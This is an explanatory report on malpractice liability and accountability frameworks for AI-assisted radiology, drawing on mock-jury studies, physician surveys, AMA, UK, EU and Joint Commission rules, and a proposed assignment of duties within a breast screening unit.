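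Bernstein says in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* that people tend to think "AI is magic" and become more sympathetic to the radiologist when they learn that it makes mistakes. This explanation fits the false discovery rate better than the false omission rate, which at 1% makes the AI sound almost perfect. Participants who heard the 1% figure may have thought it reasonable to agree with such a reliable system.

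The defence could cite an even higher false discovery rate in breast screening. In Kelly and colleagues' test on past NHS cases, only about 14% of the AI's flags were for women diagnosed with cancer within 39 months, so the false discovery rate was about 86%.

The same test shows how a false omission rate can mislead a jury. The AI's rate was about 0.8%, although it failed to flag 46% of the cancers. Because cancer is rare in screening, even software that never flagged anyone would have had a false omission rate of only 1.7%. A patient's lawyer could respond by telling the jury the AI's sensitivity. The lawyer could also argue that the false discovery rate is an average, and that a flag with a very high score is less likely to be false.

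### Reading the scan before and after the AI

Bernstein's team next tested whether the way the radiologist worked affected jurors' judgement. This experiment, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, again involved a brain bleed, so its results may not apply to cancer.

The 282 participants read about a 50-year-old with stroke symptoms. Doctors needed a CT scan to rule out bleeding before giving a drug that would make any bleed worse. The AI correctly flagged the scan as abnormal, but the radiologist saw no bleed. The patient received the drug and suffered irreversible brain damage.

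The preprint *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* reports that 106 of 142 participants (74.7%) sided against the radiologist when the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. When the radiologist read the scan without the AI and then again with it, reaching the same wrong conclusion both times, 74 of 140 (52.9%) did. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) points out that the second figure is close to the result for cases without AI.

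The experiment cannot show whether jurors cared more about the number of readings or about the radiologist forming an opinion before seeing the AI's. Bernstein acknowledged in AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026) that reading twice takes longer. With a safety net like the one in PRAIM, the radiologist would look again only when the AI disagreed. This might offer similar legal protection for less work, because a disputed case would look much the same to a juror as one in which the radiologist always reads twice.

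Reading the scan before seeing the AI's result may protect the radiologist in court but not patients, since Agarwal and colleagues found no evidence that it improved diagnosis. It is also unclear whether reading twice would help the defence if the AI had missed the bleed too.

### Would medical experts judge differently?

In Germany, no jury decides these cases, and courts usually rely on an independent medical expert. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) tested whether German physicians judge their colleagues as US laypeople do. It took its scenario from an earlier US experiment, *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021). In this treatment scenario, a physician accepts or rejects an AI's advice on the chemotherapy dose for ovarian cancer, and the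 patient comes to harm.

The analysis covered 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians, who rated how reasonable the physician's decision was on a scale from 1 to 7. When the AI recommended the standard dose, US adults gave an average rating of 5.45 to a physician who accepted the advice and 4.74 to one who rejected it. German physicians gave higher ratings overall, but the gap was similar, with 6.03 for accepting and 5.31 for rejecting. When the AI recommended a nonstandard dose, all three groups rated accepting and rejecting the advice about equally.

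The lower rating for a physician who rejected the standard dose could reflect the unusual treatment, but the AI's advice also seems to have influenced US adults' judgement. They rated the same nonstandard dose at 5.16 when the AI had recommended it and 4.74 when the AI had advised against it.

These results suggest that replacing jurors with medical experts would not remove the disadvantage of contradicting an AI. However, choosing a dose is very different from dismissing a mark on a scan, and even the physicians who rejected the AI's advice got average ratings above the midpoint of the scale. The German physicians all worked at academic hospitals and may have had less legal experience than court-appointed experts.

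### What a real trial would add

The mock jurors in Bernstein's experiments read a short written case and answered alone. Jurors in a real trial could see the scan, hear experts for both sides and discuss the evidence before reaching a verdict.

Discussion among jurors could make the differences larger. Suppose a jury of 12 found against the radiologist whenever at least seven members held that view at the start. Based on the individual answers in the *Nature Health* experiment, this would happen in about 94% of trials after a single reading and 47% after two. Real juries often need more than a simple majority, and expert evidence could just as easily make the differences smaller, for example if an expert showed that the AI had marked the wrong part of the image.

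The participants also decided only whether the radiologist had breached a duty, not whether the breach had caused harm. Neither scenario included a second human reader or arbitration, so the experiments cannot show how jurors would react if three people had considered the AI's flag and agreed to dismiss it. Both experiments applied US rules, whereas in England a judge would normally decide a negligence claim.

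Few real verdicts exist to check these results against. In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, Brian Sheppard, a law professor who worked on the *Nature Health* study, says the findings could help hospitals decide whether to settle a claim. The experiments might therefore affect what hospitals pay patients before any court has tested the results.

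### The argument that physicians will get the blame

In 2025, *JAMA Health Forum* published a Viewpoint by Shefali Patil, Christopher Myers and Yemeng Lu-Myers on the "superhuman" burden that AI could place on physicians. It presents an argument and no new data.

An article covered in Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx* (2025) argues that hospitals expect physicians to reduce errors by relying on AI and also to know when to override it, although physicians often cannot see how it reached its result. McCombs School of Business' *Who's to Blame When AI Makes a Medical Error?* (2025) adds that legal liability will probably depend on whom society blames when the AI fails.

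The article cites other research in which people consistently considered physicians more liable than AI vendors, hospitals or regulators. It attributes this to a belief that the person using the technology controls it. *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* (Lawton, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) makes the same "liability sink" argument as Medical Protection.

Bernstein's experiments support part of this prediction, because a correct AI flag made participants judge the radiologist more harshly. But participants judged only whether the radiologist had met the duty of care and could not blame the hospital or the software maker, so the results don't show how a jury would divide responsibility among the three. Public opinion also matters less where judges or court-appointed experts have more influence.

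Patil, Myers and Lu-Myers want hospitals to give physicians checklists for assessing AI advice, track which uses of AI help patients, and train staff with simulated cases. These measures could help a hospital show that it had prepared its radiologists properly, but the article does not test whether they would reduce errors or change a jury's mind.

### Do clinicians agree with the AI to protect themselves?

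A radiologist who dismisses a correct AI flag may be harder to defend at trial, while one who recalls a healthy woman for more tests is unlikely to be sued. Baird told Penn State that this gives radiologists an incentive not to disagree with the AI, and that patients then bear the anxiety and discomfort of extra tests. Bernstein raises the same concern about "defensive medicine", or tests that clinicians order mainly to avoid being sued, in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026).

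Under the recall threshold introduced earlier, a woman's probability of cancer, p, must exceed c / (c + b), where c is the harm of an unnecessary recall and b the benefit of finding a cancer now. A radiologist who also fears a lawsuit might add a personal cost, L, for missing a cancer:

Recall when p > c / (c + b + L)

Suppose b is 49 times c, so the programme's threshold is 2%. If L is 50 times c, the radiologist's own threshold is 1%. The radiologist has this incentive even without AI, because patients can sue over any missed cancer. In the lung cancer experiment, an AI flag made a finding against the radiologist about a fifth more likely. If L rose by a fifth, to 60 times c, the threshold would fall only from 1% to 0.9%. The effect would be greater if flags also made patients more likely to sue.

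*Radiologist burnout* cites a survey of breast-imaging specialists in which more than 52% named fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress. It is much less clear whether that fear makes radiologists agree with AI.

The most direct evidence comes from an experiment by Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*. Radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions, once without AI and three times with results they believed came from an AI. The researchers deliberately made 12 of the results wrong. They told the radiologists that the AI's results would be saved in two of the AI sessions but not in the third.

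The table shows how often the radiologists made the wrong decision on those 12 X-rays. It leaves out the session in which the AI also drew boxes around suspicious areas.

| | No AI | AI result not saved | AI result saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered an unnecessary CT scan after a false flag (8 X-rays) | 51.4% | 80.5% | 86.0% |
| Missed a cancer after a false negative (4 X-rays) | 2.7% | 26.7% | 33.0% |

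Saving the AI's result raised unnecessary scans by 5.5 points (p = 0.03). Missed cancers also increased, but not statistically significantly (p = 0.13). Most of the harm came from seeing a wrong AI result, whether or not it was saved.

The evidence for defensive agreement is thin. The analysis included only five radiologists, so the difference in unnecessary scans amounts to about two decisions out of 40. The radiologists also knew they were taking part in research and could not be sued.

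Evidence from breast screening, however, suggests that readers are willing to overrule the AI. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) describes a reading study in which radiologists maintained good specificity despite false AI flags. In live screening, the arbitrators in Aberdeen and Stockholm also dismissed nearly all of the AI's extra flags. But these readers made decisions in groups, in countries where patients rarely sue individual hospital doctors. Defensive recalls may be more common in the United States, where one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, but no published study appears to have measured them there.

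A hospital would lose more than it gained by deleting the AI's output after the radiologist has read the image, even though this would reduce the pressure. Investigators would lose the score and marks they need to explain a missed cancer, and the radiologist could lose evidence that the AI had marked the wrong place.

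## What accountability frameworks exist, and what do they assign to whom?

Accountability frameworks assign duties before a patient is harmed, whereas courts decide afterwards who should pay for a missed cancer. The frameworks can be compared on four questions: who may authorise the AI's use, who oversees each case, who monitors the AI over time, and who must act after harm.

The American Medical Association (AMA) published a framework and an issue brief in October 2026. The UK's National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026) had issued its *Recommendations for a future regulatory framework* a month earlier. The EU's 2024 AI Act sets rules for AI according to its risks. The Joint Commission, the largest hospital accreditor in the United States, produced guidance with the Coalition for Health AI in 2025.

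| Framework | Who may authorise use? | Who oversees each case? | Who monitors? | Who must act after harm? | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMA | The healthcare provider, on the evidence | Whoever the provider assigns, and oversight can change | The provider | Those who had the authority, control and knowledge to prevent it | No |
| UK National Commission | The regulator, in stages, then the provider | Trained healthcare professionals | The maker, the provider and the regulator | The maker and the provider report the problem | No |
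| EU AI Act | An independent body checks the product, then the hospital decides | People the hospital appoints | The maker and the hospital | The hospital suspends use and alerts the maker | Yes, for medical devices from August 2028 |
| Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI | The hospital's governance group | No specific role | The hospital, with the maker's help | The hospital, through voluntary reports | No |

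At the end of 2026, none of these oversight duties legally binds breast screening units yet. The units' current legal duties come mostly from older laws on medical devices, radiation and patient safety.

### The American Medical Association

The AMA's framework of 13 October covers agentic AI that performs clinical functions, which can include triage and diagnosis. According to Kallur's summary in the National Law Review, a healthcare provider first defines the AI's task, patients and setting. The provider then looks for evidence that the AI can do that task, with a stricter review where failure would do more harm. The evidence determines what the AI may do and how much human oversight it needs. Finally, the provider decides who is accountable for the risks and outcomes.

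The central principle is that clinical authority "should be earned through evidence and maintained through demonstrated performance". Providers should therefore keep reviewing both the evidence and the AI's authority. A breast unit could, for example, start the AI as an extra reader whose flags can only lead to another look. If a year of local results justified it, the AI could replace the second reader. The unit would return it to the extra-reader role if its flag rate suddenly changed.

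The provider still decides how much evidence is enough, and it has a financial interest in that decision because it saves money when the AI takes over more of the reading. The framework is not binding, and no outside body has to agree that the evidence justifies the AI's authority.

The framework also differs from the AMA's own policy. In June, the AMA's House of Delegates adopted the principle that AI should be an assistive tool and not an autonomous decision-maker. An AI second reader could satisfy both the framework and the policy, because a human still reads every mammogram. An AI that discharges patients on its own, as DERM does in the NHS, could meet the October framework with enough evidence but would still breach the June policy.

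To assign accountability, the provider considers each participant's authority, control, knowledge of the risks, and ability to prevent or reduce harm. A radiologist who dismisses an accurate AI-drawn box without looking at the tissue has all four. If somebody changes the operating point overnight and the AI stops flagging a type of tumour, the radiologist has none of the four with respect to the missing flags, but must still answer for their own reading of the image.

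The issue brief followed on 29 October. Fierce Healthcare's *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?* (2026) describes it as a more detailed account of how physicians, developers and healthcare organisations should share responsibility. The AMA argues that physicians should not have to stand between AI and patient harm when much of the AI's development and deployment is outside their control, as Vaidya (2026) reports in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*. Under AMA guidance on their role, physicians are still responsible for weighing the evidence and making decisions that suit each patient.

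#### The state medical boards

On 12 November, the AMA and the Federation of State Medical Boards released the proceedings of a joint forum on accountability for AI. The federation represents the boards that license and discipline US doctors. *AMA and FSMB Release Proceedings on Accountability and Responsibility for AI* (2026) lists modernising oversight, addressing liability and preparing the workforce as the priorities. The proceedings record a discussion, so they create no new duties.

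The boards' involvement matters because they can discipline a doctor but not a software company. In its 2024 guidance, the federation said that physicians who choose to use AI accept responsibility for responding appropriately to its recommendations. This suits a doctor who bought a product for their own practice, but not a screening radiologist, because someone else chose the software and decided how to use it.

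If a cancer is missed after a hospital ignored a fault in the AI, the hospital might therefore bear most of the accountability under the AMA's test, but the state board could investigate only the radiologist.

### The UK National Commission

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in the UK, set up the National Commission in September 2025 as an independent advisory body. According to the MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), the Commission gathered evidence from more than 12,000 people. It published 44 recommendations on 10 September 2026.

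The Commission wants the MHRA to authorise new AI in stages, which the press release compares to L-plates for learner drivers. Clinicians would use a new product under close supervision until evidence from real care showed it was safe. This resembles the AMA's idea of earned authority, except that a regulator would decide when the AI was ready for full authorisation. A hospital would still have to decide whether its own staff and scanners were ready.

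#### Contracts, reporting and training

Recommendation 28, as summarised by Mondaq, is among those that would most affect a breast unit's daily work. It says contracts between manufacturers and healthcare providers should state who delivers each risk control and who meets each regulatory requirement. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* explains that, without clear contracts, frontline staff could be "left carrying the full weight of post-deployment responsibilities".

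Contracts are a good way to settle who tests an update or supplies the logs. But the radiologist and the patient do not sign them, and a small hospital may have to accept the maker's terms. A contract can also give a duty to someone who cannot carry it out. For example, it may require the hospital to detect a drop in the AI's accuracy when the maker will not release the scores needed to do so.

In Recommendation 18, the Commission calls for clear and, where appropriate, standardised ways to report and share information about how AI performs. This could help hospitals notice when the same software misses similar cancers in several places. The Commission also wants the public to be able to search for a device's safety information, including adverse incidents. It wants the MHRA to have stronger enforcement powers, which HTN reports could include fines for makers who break the law.

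Under Recommendation 33, healthcare providers should make sure staff are well equipped to use AI. The French experiment with second readers suggests that training alone may not achieve much.

#### Who pays remains open

Respondents to the Commission's call for evidence disagreed about whether the healthcare professional using the AI, the healthcare provider or the manufacturer should be liable, according to Patient Safety Learning. HTN reports that the Commission asked the Department of Health and Social Care to bring organisations together so that patients have access to redress after substandard care. In making this request, the Commission did not choose which of the three should be liable.

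Respondents were more united about regulation. HTN reports that 73% disagreed that the current framework was enough to ensure safety and performance standards, and 65% wanted more work on monitoring products after they go on sale. People who answer a call for evidence often have strong views, so these percentages do not represent the public or the health service as a whole.

#### The government's response

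On 6 October, the government accepted all 44 recommendations (Health Research Authority, *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published*, 2026). The same day, the MHRA opened applications for the third phase of AI Airlock, a programme for testing the regulation of medical AI. This phase will focus on monitoring products in use.

Acceptance has not changed anyone's legal duties. Burges Salmon's *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring* (2026) lists ten priorities for the following year, including risk controls for deployment, staff training and stronger accountability, but no immediate change in the law. The government has promised legislative reform led by the MHRA, according to Gowling WLG's *AI In Healthcare* (2026).

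A Health Bill would also give ministers the power to create a licensing system for medical devices. Arnold & Porter's *Virtual And Digital Health Digest* (2026) says the MHRA could then assess and license devices itself instead of relying on outside approved bodies. Later regulations would set out the details.

Money and staff will matter as much as the new rules. Jennifer Dixon, chief executive of the Health Foundation, said in the MHRA's press release that "the real test" was whether the NHS had the capacity, skills and systems to monitor AI on the scale now needed. The Health Foundation supported the Commission's research.

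### The EU AI Act

The AI Act classes a medical device as high-risk if it uses AI and an independent body must assess it before sale. That covers most cancer-detection software. The Act calls the maker a provider and the hospital that uses the software a deployer, and gives each separate duties.

Article 14 concerns the design. The maker must build the system so that the people overseeing it can:

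- understand what it can and cannot do
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard or reverse the output
- stop the system safely.

Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the amount of human oversight required depends on the AI's risks, its autonomy and the setting. The article does not require a clinician to check every case. A system that marks mammograms for a radiologist could comply, and so could a more autonomous one if people supervised it closely enough in other ways.

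Cognizant's *Who is accountable when clinical AI gets it wrong?* (2026) summarises the hospital's main duties under Article 26. The hospital must follow the maker's instructions, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If it has reason to think the AI presents a serious risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the maker and the authorities.

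A radiologist who can dismiss a flag has authority over that patient's case, but not over the AI system. If a hospital lets nobody in the department switch the AI off, it has not given its overseers enough authority to protect later patients.

#### Gaps for cancer screening

Hospitals must keep the logs that the AI generates automatically for at least six months, unless other law requires longer. Most interval cancers appear more than six months after screening. If a woman returned with a tumour a year after her screening, a hospital that had deleted its logs at six months could have met the Act's minimum and still have no logs from the screening to give investigators.

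The Act also requires deployers to tell people when some kinds of high-risk AI help to make decisions about them. The rule covers listed uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, but not software that is high-risk only because it is a medical device. A woman's right to know that AI read her mammogram would therefore have to come from national law or the screening programme's own policy.

Reporting has a similar gap. For medical devices, the Act leaves the reporting of most serious injuries to device law and requires separate reports mainly for breaches of fundamental rights. A missed cancer would usually be reported through the existing device system, which has its own weaknesses.

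#### When the duties begin

The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk AI. These duties are now due to apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for products already covered by EU safety law, including medical devices.

Software on the market before the deadline generally has to meet the high-risk duties only if its design later changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities will eventually have to comply anyway. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed revising device law so that most of these duties would no longer apply directly to medical devices. Hospitals buying AI in 2027 therefore cannot be sure which rules will govern it throughout its use.

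In response to a consultation on which AI counts as high-risk, the device makers' trade group MedTech Europe also raised concerns about legal uncertainty for devices that combine AI with fixed rules, according to Arnold & Porter.

### Joint Commission guidance and hospital committees

The Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI published guidance on the use of AI in health care in September 2025. It covers governance, privacy and transparency, data security, quality monitoring, safety reporting, risk and bias, and training. Under the guidance, a hospital should have a formal group that oversees AI, should check products before and after adopting them, and should report safety events confidentially so that other hospitals can learn from them.

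The guidance is voluntary and does not specify who should oversee an individual case. But if the Joint Commission turned it into accreditation standards, few hospitals could ignore it, because accreditation is the usual way for US hospitals to show that they qualify for payments from Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people.

Some hospitals already have a committee of this kind. At UMass Memorial Health in Massachusetts, the committee includes clinicians, IT staff, lawyers, risk managers, ethicists and people who work on health equity, as Cheney reports for HealthLeaders. The AMA recommends a three-tier structure in which senior leaders delegate work to trusted people in their own areas.

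Hospitals seem to publish the membership of these committees more readily than their decisions, with some exceptions. *Standing on FURM Ground* (Callahan et al., 2024) describes how Stanford Health Care assessed six AI tools. The team considered ethics, costs and technical feasibility, and simulated whether staff would have time to act on the output. Two of the tools moved on to planning and implementation. The other four had not when the paper appeared, though Stanford had not necessarily refused them.

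*The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson et al., 2021) describes how the University of Michigan's hospital switched off its Epic sepsis alerts in April 2020 because the Covid-19 pandemic had changed the mix of patients and the model was raising spurious alerts. Cognizant points out that the FDA had not cleared this model, so hospitals were the only organisations checking it.

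Michigan acted more than a year before its researchers published their test of the model, so it did not need a sensitivity figure to see that something was wrong. A breast unit could likewise act on a sudden change in its AI's flag rate.

### Who does what in a breast unit?

Suppose an English breast unit replaces its second human reader with an AI. The director of screening is the clinical lead, and the hospital's board controls the budget and signs the contract. The table uses the AMA's test of authority, control, knowledge and ability to prevent harm. "Owner" means the person or body that must answer if the work is not done.

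| Duty | Maker | Hospital board | Clinical lead | Reader | What the frameworks leave open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating point | Supplies accuracy figures for each setting | Pays for enough arbitrators | **Owner:** chooses the setting after local tests | Reports a rise in false flags | Silent on who chooses |
| Arbitration rule | Explains what the marks mean | Approves the rule | **Owner:** writes the rule and trains staff | Follows the rule | Silent |
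| Overrule log | Makes scores and marks available | Pays for long-term storage | **Owner:** looks for patterns | Records why they dismissed a flag | The EU minimum for logs is too short |
| Software update | Gives notice and test results | Secures the right to delay it | **Owner:** accepts or refuses it | Knows which version is running | Conflict between fast updates and local tests |
| Suspension | Warns of known faults | Keeps enough readers to work without the AI | **Owner:** names who can stop it on each shift | Raises concerns | The EU duty falls on the hospital, not a named person |
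| Interval cancer review | Looks for similar misses elsewhere | Reads the yearly results | **Owner:** organises the reviews | Learns from the results | Silent on cancers that both readers missed |
| Telling the patient | Provides the records | **Owner:** makes sure it happens | Explains the findings | Does not lead the meeting | Conflict over whether she must know that AI took part |

#### The operating point

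All four frameworks cover many kinds of clinical AI, which helps explain why they leave the operating point to others. In the EU, however, the clinical lead could not choose it freely, because Article 26 requires the hospital to follow the maker's instructions. A hospital that substantially modifies a high-risk system can also take on the maker's legal duties. The unit should therefore agree a range of settings with the maker before signing the contract. In Aberdeen, the developer set the local operating points, which avoided this problem.

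#### Software updates

The National Commission wants wider use of change plans like those the FDA accepts. Mills & Reeve's *AI In Healthcare* (2026) presents these plans as a way to avoid repeated regulatory submissions. Makers could then release updates faster, but a breast unit would still need time to re-test each one.

The unit can usually stay on the old version while it tests the update. But if the update fixes a security weakness or a fault that is already harming patients, the clinical lead may have to stop using the AI until the tests are finished, which is possible only if the board has kept enough human readers.

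#### Telling the patient

The National Commission recommends a proportionate way of keeping patients informed about AI in their care, and the Joint Commission's guidance encourages hospitals to tell patients where appropriate. The EU AI Act's duty to inform people does not cover most medical devices. Whether a woman is told that software read her mammogram could therefore depend on her country, even if the software is the same.

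When a woman is diagnosed with cancer, English services already have to offer her the result of a review if the cancer was obvious. If the AI marked a faint tumour and the arbitrators reasonably dismissed the mark, none of the four frameworks clearly requires the unit to tell her about it. Before the first such case, the hospital board should decide whether to tell women about these marks, because a decision made after a complaint could look like an attempt to hide something.

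### Do shared duties mean that nobody answers?

The table assigns every duty to several people, which raises what the political theorist Dennis Thompson in 1980 called the problem of many hands: when many people contribute to a result, it becomes hard to hold any of them responsible. Cognizant applies the idea to clinical AI, whose output depends on developers, data suppliers, hospital IT staff, the chosen settings and the clinician.

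Suppose an upgrade to a mammography machine halves the AI's flag rate, and four months later the AI fails to flag a woman's tumour. The AI's maker says its software has not changed, the machine's maker says the upgrade worked as intended, the IT department says it installed the upgrade correctly, and the radiologist says no flag appeared. All four could be right. If the hospital asked nobody to check the flag rate after an upgrade, saying that they all "share responsibility" would not help the woman or prevent the next miss.

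The usual response is to name one owner for each duty. Here the clinical lead would have to explain why nobody noticed the change, but would not necessarily be at fault. The lead might show that the IT department never told them about the upgrade, and the hospital would then know which step to fix.

Legal responsibility for a mammogram is already divided among several people. In Great Britain, the Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations 2017 give separate duties to the employer, the person who refers the patient, the practitioner who justifies the exposure and the operator who carries it out. One person can hold more than one role, but the employer must have procedures that identify who may act in each.

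#### Limits of naming an owner

In the table, the clinical lead owns six of the seven duties. A lead who also reads mammograms and runs an assessment clinic may not have time to do them properly, and could replace the radiologist in the moral crumple zone. The AMA's test offers the lead some protection. If the lead asked for two more arbitrators and the board refused, the board had the authority and ability to prevent the harm and should answer for it.

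Some duties also need to be split between the maker and the hospital. The maker has to test a software update before releasing it, and the hospital has to test it before using it. If one person at the hospital is solely responsible for updates, that person can refuse a bad version but cannot make the maker write a better one. The contract has to name someone at the company who must respond by a set deadline.

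The clinical lead may have moved to another hospital by the time an interval cancer appears, so the duty should belong to the post rather than the person. The post should have a deputy, and the records should pass to whoever holds it next.

Even when a hospital names internal owners, a patient should not have to work out which of them to approach. The hospital should answer to her as one organisation, give her a single contact, and settle the division of responsibility with its staff and the maker afterwards. This would also prevent the lead, the board and the maker from each sending her to the others.

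The case for named owners rests on reasoning and on experience in areas such as radiation safety. No published study appears to have compared missed cancers or response times in hospitals with and without a named owner for their AI. A unit can test its own arrangements by choosing a fault, such as the flag rate doubling on a Friday afternoon, and asking the readers, the IT department and the maker separately who would stop the AI. If they give different names, the unit does not yet have an owner for that duty, even if its policy names one.
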